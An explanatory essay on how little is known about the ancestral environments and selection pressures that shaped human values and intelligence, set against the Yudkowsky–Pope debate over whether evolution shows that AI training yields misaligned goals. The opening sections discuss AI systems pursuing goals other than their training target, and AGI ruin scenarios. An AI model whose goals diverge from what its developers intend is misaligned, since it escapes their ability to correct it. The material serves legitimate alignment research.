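# Uncertainty about the human ancestral environment and the selection pressures behind human values and intelligence

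## What is human evolution used to show about AI, and what would have to be known?

Human evolution is the only natural process known to have produced general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including new ones. People who try to forecast the behaviour of advanced artificial intelligence therefore often treat human evolution as evidence. Natural selection acted on human ancestors for millions of years, and the values and abilities it produced might hint at what an AI's training will produce.

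In August 2022 Quintin Pope, who writes on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), objected that evidence from human evolution is hard to use. He wrote that "we are deeply uncertain about the details of the human ancestral environment" and about which traits were under which selection pressure. He added that nobody is sure exactly what pressure made humans so generally intelligent.

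Pope was answering an argument in *AGI ruin* (2022), which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published two months earlier. It is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), built with present methods, will kill everyone. Item 16 in MIRI's copy concerns the loss function, the numerical score that training pushes down. Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not give the AI that function as its goal. His evidence is that selection favoured reproductive success alone, yet humans do not explicitly pursue it. He calls this "the only case we know about".

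### How selection works, with sugar as the example

The taste for sugar is a common example in this debate. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and reproduction, conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* credits to the geneticist Richard Lewontin and later authors. Suppose some members of an ancient population liked sweet food more than others did, and their children inherited this preference. If those with the stronger preference also ate more ripe fruit, survived more lean seasons and left more descendants, the preference would spread over many generations. A selection pressure is a feature of the environment, such as the scarcity of calories in this example, that makes carriers of some heritable traits leave more descendants than others.

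Researchers can check the first two conditions in living people. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025) analysed the ratings that 1,435 British and Finnish twins gave to a 20 per cent sucrose solution. The ratings varied considerably, and by the study's cut-offs 42 per cent of the British twins and 24 per cent of the Finns disliked the solution. Identical twins' ratings were more alike than those of non-identical twins, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.21 respectively in the British sample. From such comparisons, they estimated heritability, the share of variation within a population due to additive genetic differences, at 30 to 48 per cent.

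What the twins cannot supply is the third condition as it stood in the past. A textbook formula, the breeder's equation, makes the gap plain:

R = h² × S

R is the change in a population's average from one generation to the next, and h² is heritability. S is the difference between the parents' average, weighting each parent by number of children, and the whole population's average. If parents like sugar ten points more than the whole population does, and heritability is 0.3, the next generation's average rises by three points. The twin study estimates h² for people alive now. Selection pressure enters the equation through S, and Pope's complaint is largely about S. To measure it for an extinct population, someone would have to know what individuals liked and how many children each of them had.

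The "ancestral environment" of a human trait means the physical and social conditions in which selection favoured it, and those conditions may differ from trait to trait. Most newborn mammals prefer sweetness, for example, as Armitage and colleagues note. The Western chimpanzees in *Taste responsiveness of Western chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus) to five food-associated saccharides* liked sucrose best, then fructose, then glucose, maltose and lactose, which is close to the order of sweetness that humans report. Squirrel monkeys, spider monkeys and ruffed lemurs show much the same order, as does the white-faced saki, a South American monkey, according to *Is sugar as sweet to the palate as seeds are appetizing*, but pigtail macaques do not.

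Humans most likely inherited the taste from a primate that lived tens of millions of years before the first hominins, the species on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee line. Bands of hunter-gatherers on a savannah, the usual picture of the ancestral environment, may have kept the taste in place, but it did not begin with them. Evolutionary psychologists' concept of the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) allows for this, because each adaptation has its own EEA, defined as the statistical composite of the selection pressures that produced it.

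An adaptation is a trait that spread because of an effect it had on reproduction. A by-product is a trait that came along with an adaptation without itself being favoured by selection. The liking for ripe fruit is plausibly an adaptation. The liking for sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, has to be a by-product, since our ancestors never tasted it. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) adds a third category, random noise.

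A trait's present usefulness is a poor guide to whether selection built it for that use. Gould and Vrba (1982) complained that biologists tended to confuse a trait's history with its current function, and they coined the word "exaptation" for a feature that enhances fitness now but that selection did not build for its present role. Skill at algebra, for example, is useful now, but Stone Age people did not do algebra, so the skill must rest on mental abilities that spread for some other reason.

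Even the usual evolutionary explanation for why people like sugar is partly conjecture. Armitage and colleagues say it is "generally believed" that an inborn liking for sweet tastes draws children to breast milk and fruit and helps meet the energy needs of growth. They also point out that some children dislike sweet tastes.

Inclusive genetic fitness is success in passing on one's genes, counting effects on relatives in proportion to relatedness. Suppose a forager gives her sister some honey, and the gift means that, on average, the forager has 0.2 fewer children and her sister has 0.6 more. Full sisters share half their genes by descent, so the gift adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the forager's inclusive fitness and subtracts 0.2, and an inherited tendency to share in this way will spread. Under Hamilton's rule, such a tendency spreads when relatedness times the recipient's gain exceeds the giver's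 loss.

The forager likes honey and is fond of her sister without needing to know any of this. Each is a proxy, something a creature pursues that correlated with fitness in the past. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the sugar proxy in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sweetness correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with fitness. Genes could link a taste to an existing pleasure system far more easily than they could install a concept of nutrition and attach a desire to it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar, and did not directly create a desire for calorie-dense food. The difference hardly mattered while sugar came in fruit and honey, but it matters now that people can buy sucralose, which tastes sweet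 and provides almost no calories.

### The human line in outline

The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly six to seven million years ago, though some estimates fall outside that range. The oldest fossil that many specialists assign to the genus *Homo* is about 2.8 million years old. It slightly predates the Pleistocene, which lasted from about 2.6 million to 11,700 years ago. The oldest fossils that researchers commonly class as *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. Farming began around 12,000 years ago.

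Selection acts from one generation to the next, so it helps to count time in generations. If a generation lasts 25 years, farming began about 480 generations ago, *Homo sapiens* appeared about 12,000 generations ago, and the human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly 250,000 generations ago. Farming has existed for about 0.2 per cent of the time since that split.

In the text that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky uses a shorter timeline, with farming arriving "something like 40,000 years into a 50,000 year Cro-Magnon takeoff" (Cro-Magnons were early modern humans in Europe). This dates farming about right but starts the count some 250,000 years after the first *Homo sapiens* fossils. The starting date greatly affects any estimate of how fast the human rise was.

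### What the two families of argument need

The *Evolution* page of Issa Rice's wiki of notes on AI risk lists several ways people use evolution in the debate, with examples ranging from the gap between chimpanzee and human intelligence to people eating candy. Most fall into one of two groups.

One family concerns values. Selection for fitness produced minds that value other things, such as food, friendship and beauty, so training an AI for one goal may well produce an AI that pursues another. Told in full, as a story about what happened to human beings, this needs a number of historical facts:

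- that selection built the human drives in question, and that they are not noise or the work of culture alone;
- what ancestral people wanted, and how closely the pursuit of it tracked fitness at the time;
- which present-day values are adaptations, which are by-products, and what pressures lay behind them;
- when the match between values and fitness broke down, since Yudkowsky holds that it broke late and in one fast burst, with technology such as contraception;
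- whether any ancestors differed in how much they wanted to spread their genes as such, because selection cannot act on a trait that does not vary (Pope holds that none did).

The other family concerns abilities. Human ability rose fast after the split from chimpanzees, on an evolutionary timescale, and AI may do the same during its takeoff, the period in which it goes from modest to transformative capability. The facts this would need are different:

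- how capable the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was, as a baseline;
- when ability rose, and whether it rose steadily or in bursts;
- what exactly rose: the power of individual brains, or cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent;
- whether selection had favoured intelligence all along, or began to favour it strongly only on the human line;
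- what the pressure was, and whether AI development contains anything like it.

The fourth fact can reverse the conclusion. If selection for intelligence suddenly became stronger, we would expect intelligence to rise suddenly even without a hidden threshold in intelligence itself. Culture raises a similar difficulty. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the jump in human abilities to causes specific to evolution, starting with the fact that what one generation of animals learns is ordinarily lost when that generation dies.

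### Why Pope would look elsewhere

Pope instead proposes studying how individual people acquire their values. He builds on Steve Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which starts with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm uses the pixels to select moves, and an outer algorithm, the learning procedure, edits the inner one. In the evolutionary analogy, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one.

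Pope objects that selection shapes human values only indirectly. It changes genes, which specify a learning process and reward circuits, and a person's values then form through a lifetime of experience. Someone who knew a person's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings could predict that person's values just as well without knowing the evolutionary history behind them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's internal numbers during training, acts directly on the AI's thinking, much as learning acts on a brain. Pope therefore considers human learning a closer match to AI training than evolution is.

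The twin study gives some idea of how much experience within a lifetime affects liking for sweetness. Armitage and colleagues attribute 52 to 70 per cent of the variation in this liking to surroundings that twins do not share, a figure that includes measurement error. But these numbers describe differences between people and do not show how much genes contribute to the liking most people share.

Pope also argues that human learning provides more evidence than human evolution does, and that this evidence is more accessible. Billions of people have learned values, each with somewhat different circuits and experiences, whereas the human species evolved once. Learning is also still happening, so researchers can observe it and intervene. For example, a psychologist can give a volunteer sugar water but can't run that experiment on *Homo erectus*. Pope reasons that if two sources of evidence are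 otherwise equal, the more accessible one should supply more of what we know.

Pope's argument depends heavily on the condition "otherwise equal", which Yudkowsky would not grant. In his list, Yudkowsky responds to readers who might prefer other data by saying that evolution is the only observed case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. One case that closely resembles AI development might be better evidence than a billion that do not. Pope therefore has to show that his preferred evidence is more similar to AI development, not just more accessible, and he has a separate argument for that.

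He also sets a high standard for historical knowledge, asking for exact measurements of every pressure that might have affected human values. He says that nobody is close to having them, which is surely true, but an argument does not need them if it relies only on the direction of one pressure, or only on the fact that one proxy stopped tracking fitness.

Pope gave rough weights, which he described as "not very deeply considered", to different sources of evidence for predicting how an AI's inner goals will relate to its training. He gave about 60 per cent to human learning and about 4 per cent to human evolution. The other 36 per cent went to a mix that included economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and results from machine learning. One commenter took the 4 per cent as the genetic share of human values, and asked whether a snake with human-level intelligence, raised among people,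 would then have values that were 96 per cent human. Pope replied that he was weighting evidence about AI, not estimating where human values come from, and that such a snake would probably value very different things because it lacked human reward circuits. In a later note he wrote that he had learned more about deep learning theory and had moved "quite a lot" of weight towards current results in machine learning, but he gave no new percentages.

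Even if Pope is right about the state of historical knowledge, not every conclusion about AI depends on the missing details. No knowledge of the Pleistocene is needed to confirm that people enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. But evidence about how well the taste for sugar served fitness before farming, or whether kindness arose in anything like the same way, has to come from fossils, genes, living foragers and other species.

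## How can a past selection pressure be inferred?

In 1969 the British psychiatrist John Bowlby tried to explain why young children all over the world become strongly attached to their mothers, and why separation distresses them so much. According to Laland and Brown's chapter *Evolutionary psychology*, in their book *Sense and Nonsense*, he argued that clinging had greatly improved infants' chances of survival in small foraging societies, where members of our genus lived for most of its two million years. He therefore did not consider it a disorder, even if it has no survival value today. He coined the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" (EEA) for that past setting.

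According to Hagen's *Controversies surrounding evolutionary psychology*, the anthropologist Donald Symons brought the concept of the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) into the study of the evolved mind in 1979. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides then built a research programme on it. Many readers took the EEA to be a place, usually the African savannah of the Pleistocene. Critics objected that our ancestors had lived in many habitats and that the concept treated a changeable past as uniform.

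Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, describe the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) as a statistical composite, "not a place or a habitat, or even a time period". It includes every property of ancestral surroundings that affected how well carriers of a given adaptation reproduced, with each property weighted by how often ancestors met it and how much it affected their fitness.

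Uncommon conditions can outweigh typical ones if their effects are large enough. Suppose a readiness to share meat gives its carriers 1 per cent more children in eight generations out of ten, and 5 per cent fewer in the other two, when food runs short. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 per cent, so selection works against sharing even though sharers had more children in most generations.

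The selection pressures behind each adaptation also have their own time span. According to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Environments of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA)*, the daylight that shaped colour vision has been roughly constant for hundreds of millions of years, while the hunting and pair-bonding that selected for human fathers investing in their children go back perhaps two million years.

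This definition answers the complaint about variety, because a weighted average can include any amount of variation. But instability makes the average much harder to estimate. Laland, Brown and two colleagues pointed out in *Darwin in Mind* (Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues, 2011) that the Pleistocene was far from stable and that even the pattern of its variation kept changing. If one generation in ten had been hungry in the meat example, instead of two, the average would be +0.4 per cent and selection would favour sharing. Researchers can use Tooby and Cosmides's definition to work out what to measure, but they have to find the measurements elsewhere.

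### From problem to trait, and from trait to problem

*Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* (Nettle and Scott-Phillips, 2023) describes two ways of linking a trait to a past problem. Forward engineering starts with a problem that ancestors must have faced and predicts a trait that would have solved it. Reverse engineering starts with a trait that people have now and works back to a problem it may have solved.

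Cosmides's work on cheating, published in 1989, is a famous case of forward engineering. Buller sets out her reasoning in *Evolutionary Psychology* before attacking it. Unrelated people can gain by helping each other, but anyone who takes help and gives none in return gains even more, so selection should favour people who can spot such cheats. Cosmides concluded that the human mind should contain a mechanism specialised for detecting them.

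She looked for it with a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Volunteers see four two-sided cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q". They have to turn over the cards that could prove the rule false, which are always P and not-Q. When the rule is "if a card has an R on one side, it has a 2 on the other" and the cards show R, J, 2 and 8, an average of 4 per cent of people correctly choose R and 8. But 73 per cent correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old when the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19.

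Cosmides then invented an island where only married men, who wear facial tattoos, may eat an aphrodisiac root. 75 per cent of her volunteers correctly checked the cards for the man eating the root and the man without a tattoo. When she reversed the rule, so that logic called for the other two cards, people still tended to look for the cheat.

Buller thinks there is no good evidence here that selection built a mechanism for detecting cheats. He argues that the brain overproduces connections early in life and then prunes them in response to experience, so an adult can have specialised circuits that selection never favoured individually. Evolutionary psychologists also disagree about how to explain people's performance on such reasoning tasks, and Nettle and Scott-Phillips mention rival evolutionary explanations. Even a perfect experimental result would add only a little to our knowledge of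 the past, because Cosmides assumed at the start that ancestors traded favours and sometimes cheated.

Bowlby's own argument about attachment ran in the other direction, from an observable trait to a past selection pressure. He began with toddlers' distress at separation and inferred that infants who stayed close to their mothers had been more likely to survive. But several dangers could explain the same trait. An infant alone might starve, freeze, or be killed by a predator or a hostile stranger. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to derive a further prediction from each, such as whether darkness or an unfamiliar face should upset a child more, and test it.

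A trait may also not have evolved to solve any problem. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned that biologists could mistake by-products for adaptations, and Gould repeated the warning to evolutionary psychologists in 1997. Hagen replies that the biologist George Williams had already supplied the remedy in 1966, which is to look for evidence of design. The lens of the eye, for example, has a shape that focuses light on the retina, and very few other shapes would do that. Tooby and Cosmides count economy, efficiency, precision and reliability among the signs of design, and they judge a trait by how unlikely it is to fit a problem so well by chance. This test works well for eyes but less well for a trait such as distress, which has few parts to examine.

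### How precisely can anyone describe the problem?

In Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*, Buller argues that descriptions of the problems ancestral humans faced are either too general to be informative or too speculative. Ancestral humans certainly had to attract mates, but so does every sexually reproducing animal. Male bowerbirds build decorated bowers, male hangingflies offer captured prey, and male sedge warblers sing, so knowing that humans had to attract mates gives no clue to how they did it. A more precise description of the problem would give a clue, but Buller considers any such description speculative, because fossils preserve very little about social life and living foragers differ too much from one another to settle the matter.

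Lewontin pointed out that an animal's existing habits help determine which features of its surroundings exert selection. Tree bark matters to a woodpecker but not to a thrush, while a thrush uses stones to break snail shells and a woodpecker ignores them. To identify the problems that shaped the human mind, researchers would therefore already need to know a good deal about the earlier mind that faced them.

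The taste for sugar is a seemingly easy case that illustrates Buller's dilemma. Nettle and Scott-Phillips describe a simple evolutionary account of obesity in which sweet and fatty foods were scarce, so selection did not favor a mechanism to limit the appetite for them. These foods may well have been scarce, but the account's prediction fails. Physiologists have known for decades that people do have mechanisms that regulate sugar intake, and obesity in Western countries mainly affects the poor, not those who can afford to eat whatever they like. The evidence better fits a more sophisticated account in which the body responds to how reliable its food supply is. But "food was scarce" and "food was unpredictable" are both fair descriptions of the past, and they predict different appetites.

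Philosophers call this the grain problem, since one can describe the same situation coarsely or finely. Avoiding a leopard might be a problem of its own, part of avoiding predators, or part of staying alive. A narrow mechanism seems the natural solution to a narrow problem, while a broad problem suggests something like general learning. Tooby and Cosmides took their divisions from existing theories in evolutionary biology, which treat topics such as parental care and the exchange of favours separately. Nettle and Scott-Phillips call this a gambit. It produced testable ideas, but selection need not have divided the mind along the same lines.

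More knowledge of the past would help, but it is not clear how much would be enough. *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology* (2005) argues that any solution may lead back through earlier and earlier EEAs, with no principled place to stop.

### Lewontin's standard and the arithmetic of selection

Lewontin went further than Buller. He wrote in a 1998 essay that "we cannot know" how cognition arose and spread, and added, "Tough luck". Music Cognition's *Can we know the evolution of human cognition?* (2012) reprints the remark. Downes, in *Evolution of Mind(s)*, says evolutionary psychology was quickly gaining adherents when the essay appeared, and reads it partly as a response to their optimism.

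Lewontin was pessimistic because he expected an explanation by selection to show that ancestors differed in the trait, that they passed these differences on, and that the differences affected how many offspring they left. He also expected it to identify what in their way of life made the trait advantageous.

Biologists can sometimes meet this standard in humans. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause anaemia. Some populations carry the gene and others do not, and researchers have matched its presence to that of malaria. Buller points out that this comparison works because people differ. Evolutionary psychologists, however, mostly study traits that they believe everyone shares. Tooby and Cosmides themselves observe that a gene that has spread to the whole population no longer produces heritable differences, so methods that rely on differences cannot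 detect it. They conclude that such methods miss most of what selection has built. But the same fact means that when selection has spread a gene to everyone, it leaves the least evidence of the kind Lewontin wanted.

The breeder's equation shows how those missing quantities would determine a trait's response to selection. For a single trait, the response is R = h²S, where h² is heritability and S is the difference between the trait's mean among the selected parents and its mean in the population before selection. For several traits, geneticists separate each trait's effect on fitness from the effects of the others. The selection gradient, β, is the change in relative fitness per unit of a trait when the other traits stay fixed.

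If G is the trait's additive genetic variance and P its total variance, then h² = G/P and S = Pβ. Putting these into the breeder's equation gives

R = (G/P) × Pβ = Gβ

The equation keeps the form R = Gβ for several traits, but R and β become lists with one entry per trait. G becomes a table of the genetic variance of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair. A positive covariance means that genes that raise one trait tend to come with a rise in the other.

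Take two made-up traits, musicality and skill at recognising voices. Each has a genetic variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.4. Selection favours voice recognition with a gradient of 0.01 and is indifferent to musicality. Then, in each generation:

- change in musicality = 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004
- change in voice recognition = 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

Musicality rises at 80 per cent of the speed of voice recognition, although it never led anyone to have more children. If each trait has a total variance of 1 and nothing else changes, musicality rises by one standard deviation in 250 generations, or a little over 6,000 years. Geneticists call this a correlated response. By-products can spread this way, so a change in a trait does not show that selection favoured that trait.

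Someone who had measured only musicality would divide 0.004 by 0.5 and infer a gradient of 0.008, although the true gradient is zero. Measuring both traits solves the problem in principle, because the two equations together give the correct gradients of 0 and 0.01. In practice, a small error can change the answer greatly. If an error made both changes look like 0.004, the same calculation would give both traits a gradient of about 0.0044.

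The reverse mistake is also possible. If the selection gradient is 0.008 on musicality and −0.01 on voice recognition, musicality does not change (0.5 × 0.008 − 0.4 × 0.01 = 0), even though selection favours it.

Hardly any of the equation's inputs are available for an ancestral mind. Musicality, for example, does not fossilise, so its R is unknown. Researchers can estimate G in living people, but it may have been different in their ancestors, and the estimate would have to include every relevant trait. The equation also omits Lewontin's third requirement, the reason the trait was advantageous. A gradient of 0.01 on voice recognition could arise because the skill helped people find their relatives in the dark or because it helped them avoid their enemies.

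The equation also helps indicate how far back to look for selection pressures. Bolhuis and colleagues cite a review of selection in 62 species in which the median gradient was 0.16, enough to move a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations. This follows if heritability is about 0.25, since 25 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 1. At that rate, a human trait could change noticeably in a few centuries, so the pressures that matter might be more recent than the Pleistocene. But few pressures are likely to stay that strong and consistent in direction for that long, and Bolhuis and colleagues say that fast evolution is far from inevitable.

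### Smith's matching problem, and the replies

The philosopher Subrena Smith argued in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) that evolutionary psychology, as its practitioners now understand it, is impossible. Her objection concerns the link between present and ancestral mechanisms. In ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), she again set out what an evolutionary psychologist has to show: which present mechanism corresponds to which ancestral one, that the present mechanism does the job for which selection favoured the ancestral one, and that it does this job because it descends from the ancestral one.

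Smith argues that resemblance is not enough, because similar experiences could build similar circuits afresh in each generation. Reading, for example, is complex and useful. If every society had been literate for as long as anyone remembered, reading would develop in nearly everyone and could easily be mistaken for an adaptation.

Hagen answered Smith in ProSocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible*. He accepts the requirements but says that Smith shows how to meet them. There is no fossil evidence of blinking, yet she considers it highly plausible that selection favoured the blink reflex for protecting the eye, partly because birds and all groups of mammals have it. Hagen argues that if shared descent is good enough evidence for blinking, it should be good enough for mental traits that humans share with other primates. His candidates include spatial memory, attachment and maternal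 care. Hagen seems to be right, and his point strengthens Bowlby's case, since a trait that many related species share probably existed in their common ancestor.

This does not help with traits that only humans have. Hagen concedes that language is a difficult case, since no other living primate has it, and that researchers still dispute whether selection favoured language itself or some more general ability. For such traits he relies on inference to the best explanation. Scientists rarely have direct evidence for every part of a hypothesis, so they ask which hypothesis predicts the most with the fewest assumptions. He thinks that requiring direct evidence of the ancestral mechanism would rule out much of ordinary biology.

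Why Evolution Is True's *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020) likewise calls Smith's standard too strict. It recommends comparing species and running tests, such as checking whether less promiscuous men have fewer children. That test is a poor example because it measures selection today, and Tooby and Cosmides insist that present selection does not explain present design, since a trait that was once useful can be useless now.

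Tooby and Cosmides's own example, incest avoidance, is a better test. Inbreeding raises the risk of inherited disease, and in most ancestral families the children who grew up together were siblings. They therefore expect a mechanism that uses early closeness as a sign of kinship and dampens later sexual interest. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. A mechanism that relied on this cue from the past would produce that mistake. A theory that people simply do what is good for their fitness would not have predicted it, because these children had no genetic reason to avoid each other.

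The kibbutz case requires only one fact about the past, that children reared together were usually kin. Hagen thinks much of the relevant past consists of similarly basic facts. Physics and chemistry were the same as they are now, there were predators and diseases, people had parents and siblings, and women became pregnant while men did not. He estimates that this last fact alone underlies perhaps three quarters of research in evolutionary psychology. Buller's dilemma still applies to hypotheses that depend on less certain facts, such as the size of ancestral groups, how often men raised other men's children, and how dangerous strangers were. Researchers need other evidence to establish these.

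Nettle and Scott-Phillips explain why evolutionary psychologists can often manage without those details. They say the field studies how the mind works now and uses assumptions about the past mainly as a source of ideas. An idea that survives testing on living people is worth keeping even if the history behind it was vague. This is a fair defence of evolutionary psychology, but it is less helpful to people who want to know the history itself. Pope complained that nobody knows which pressures produced human values and intelligence, and an experiment on living people can succeed without answering that question.

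## In what climates, habitats and populations did humans evolve?

In 1925 the anatomist Raymond Dart described the skull of a young hominin from Taung, in South Africa, and pictured its kind living in open grassland. According to the savanna hypothesis, as *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution* summarises it, hominins had to come down from the trees and adapted to the savanna by walking on two legs. A later version, the aridity hypothesis, holds that the long drying of Africa and the spread of savanna were a major driver of hominin evolution.

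Ecologists use "savanna" for woodland with grass underneath as well as for treeless plains, so the word alone doesn't show how wooded a habitat was. According to *Dynamics of Green Sahara Periods and Their Role in Hominin Evolution*, over 99 per cent of East African hominins come from ecosystems within the savanna biome, but trees and shrubs can cover up to 80 per cent of the ground there. This evidence may over-represent dry places because it comes from soil carbonates, which form mainly where evaporation exceeds rainfall.

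*Dart and the Taung juvenile*, a review of the field, finds only two points of general agreement, that hominins almost certainly did not emerge in open grassland and that "savanna" and "forest" are both too simple to describe their habitat. At Toros-Menalla in Chad, home of one of the earliest possible hominins, microscopic plant remains point to forest, palm groves and woodland, but the animal fossils suggest grassier country.

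The evidence suggests that tree cover in East Africa rose and then fell, rather than steadily giving way to grass. *Environmental Context of Hominin Foot Evolution* uses woody-cover estimates that other researchers made from more than 1,300 analyses of ancient East African soils. By its rough grouping, the region was dry (under 30 per cent woody cover) from 7.4 to 5.5 million years ago, most wooded from 4.2 to 2.9 million years ago, and dry again from 1.9 million to 830,000 years ago.

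*Savanna tree evolutionary ages inform the reconstruction of the paleoenvironment* reports that the ages of African savanna trees suggest savanna began to spread 10 to 15 million years ago, and describes this as consistent with the savanna hypothesis. But savanna would then have existed for some three million years before the human and chimpanzee lines separated, so its arrival alone cannot explain the timing of the split.

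Early toolmakers used both open and wooded places. *Oldest Evidence of Toolmaking Hominins in a Grassland-Dominated Ecosystem* describes how they kept returning to a grassland at Kanjera, in Kenya, for hundreds or even thousands of years. The edge of the basin at Olduvai Gorge, in Tanzania, was often well wooded. Researchers can't simply fill in the details from a modern game park, because the ancient communities of large plant-eaters differed dramatically from today's, as Faith, Rowan and Du (2019) explain in *Early hominins evolved within non-analog ecosystems*. They concluded that African environments came to resemble modern ones only in the last 700,000 years, according to Cosmos' *There was life but not as we know it*.

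### Selection for coping with change

Richard Potts, a palaeoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed that no single habitat shaped the main human traits. *Revisiting the savanna hypothesis* argues that the climate records usually read as a shift to open country instead show a widening range of conditions. In *Variability selection in hominid evolution* (1998), Potts explained how such swings could affect evolution. Selection favours traits that fit the current habitat, but those traits become a handicap when conditions change. Over many swings, they give way to traits that help their carriers respond to new surroundings. In the interview *Climate and human evolution*, his examples include large brains that can process many kinds of information, and teeth and tools that can deal with many kinds of food.

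A made-up example shows why this could work. Suppose wet-country specialists leave 1.2 descendants each in a wet generation and 0.8 in a dry one, while generalists leave 1 in both. The two types have the same average, but population changes multiply across generations, so a wet generation followed by a dry one leaves the specialists with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of their starting number. If wet and dry generations alternate and each type starts with 1,000 people, there will be about 130 specialists and 1,000 generalists after 100 generations.

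The speed of the climate swings matters as much as their size. If the wet phase lasts 50 generations, or about 1,250 years, specialists will outnumber generalists by roughly 9,000 to one. In a population of a few thousand, the generalists will probably have disappeared before the dry phase, when their trait would have become useful.

The trait can still win in the long run if other populations have kept it. A population of 5,000 specialists that lost a fifth of its members in every dry generation would shrink to one person after about 38 such generations, and people who could cope with dry conditions might then move in. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* distinguishes selection on individuals, within a lifetime or over a few generations, from the elimination over many millennia of whole populations that lack a buffer against bad times. The first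 process depends on rapid fluctuations and the second on rare, severe ones, so they need different evidence.

### Two lake records

Lake beds are the best place to look for such swings, because mud builds up there in layers. Two teams have drilled long cores at sites about 700 kilometres apart in the East African Rift.

| | Koora basin, southern Kenya (Potts, Dommain and colleagues, 2020) | Chew Bahir, southern Ethiopia (Foerster, Asrat and colleagues, 2022) |
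|---|---|---|
| Period covered | about 1.08 million to 83,000 years ago | about 620,000 years ago to the present |
| Length | 139 m | 293 m, pieced together from two cores |
| Average time per centimetre | about 70 years | about 20 years |
| Steadier conditions | until about 470,000 years ago | much of the time from 620,000 to 275,000 years ago |
| Strong swings | growing from about 400,000 years ago | from about 275,000 years ago, fastest after 60,000 |

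The Koora core lies 24 kilometres from Olorgesailie, a site where hominins made large handaxes for some 700,000 years. Those toolmakers carried stone no more than 5 kilometres. By about 320,000 years ago, their successors were making smaller and more varied tools, which archaeologists call Middle Stone Age. They used pigments, and their obsidian, a volcanic glass, came from sources 25 to 95 kilometres away. About 85 per cent of the local mammal species also changed. Smaller animals that could eat varied plants and go without regular water replaced many of the giant grazers.

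In *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution*, Potts and his team reconstructed the lake and its surroundings from chemical traces, soils, and the remains of algae and plants. Dry phases made up only about 5 per cent of the half-million years before 470,000 years ago. After that, fresh water became unreliable, and grassland and woodland began to alternate. The team notes that when food is unpredictable, living hunter-gatherers tend to invest more in technology, range more widely and rely more on distant allies. They therefore propose that the new way of life took hold because it helped people cope.

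It is uncertain when the tools changed at Olorgesailie, because erosion removed the deposits there from between about 500,000 and 320,000 years ago, the period in which the change happened. The team drilled a core in the neighbouring basin to fill the gap in the environmental record, but the core can't show when the new tools first appeared. If they appeared at Olorgesailie 450,000 years ago, they came before the growing environmental swings that supposedly favoured them.

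Chew Bahir has a different climate history. In *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution*, Foerster's team estimated dryness from the ratio of potassium to zirconium in the mud and divided the record into 13 episodes. The early episodes were mostly wet and stable, with several abrupt, extreme swings. Strong, repeated cycles began about 275,000 years ago, close to when the oldest known Middle Stone Age tools in Ethiopia were made, about 279,000 years ago. People elsewhere in Ethiopia kept making handaxes well after that.

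Each core fits the tools nearest to it reasonably well, but the dates differ by more than 100,000 years. The same cause may have operated at different times in different places, or the matches may be coincidences, since a record with many swings will usually have one near any event of interest. In *Rethinking the ecological drivers of hominin evolution*, Faith, Du and colleagues criticise their field for relying on such matches to infer causes. Potts's team accepts that its hypothesis covers only southern Kenya. Middle Stone Age sites elsewhere in Africa occur in many kinds of environment, and the team suggests that flexible behaviour, once it existed, would have been useful in stable habitats too.

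*Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) objects more generally that an external pressure such as climate should push all the species that experience it in the same direction. If only one species responds in a particular way, the explanation has to include something about that species. The Koora evidence supports this. Many of the surviving mammals were more flexible than those they replaced, but only hominins exchanged obsidian. Ben‐Dor and Barkai are promoting a rival theory, in which hunters had to pursue ever smaller prey, but their objection does not depend on it. Colorado State University's *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought* reports on a study by the geologist Andrew Cohen and colleagues that also casts doubt on variability as a driver of evolutionary change.

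Vegetation did not always change when the climate did. Doiron, Colcord and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarker δ13C values record consistent savanna vegetation and variable alkalinity*, examined 40,000 years of sediment from the early Pleistocene lake at Olduvai. Wet and dry phases altered the chemistry of the water, but the surrounding savanna vegetation stayed much the same. For hominins living there, the plants would have been far more stable than the lake water. Mercader, Akuku and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion about the gorge's first known hominins in *Earliest Olduvai hominins exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago*.

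### Why a core cannot show a generation's experience

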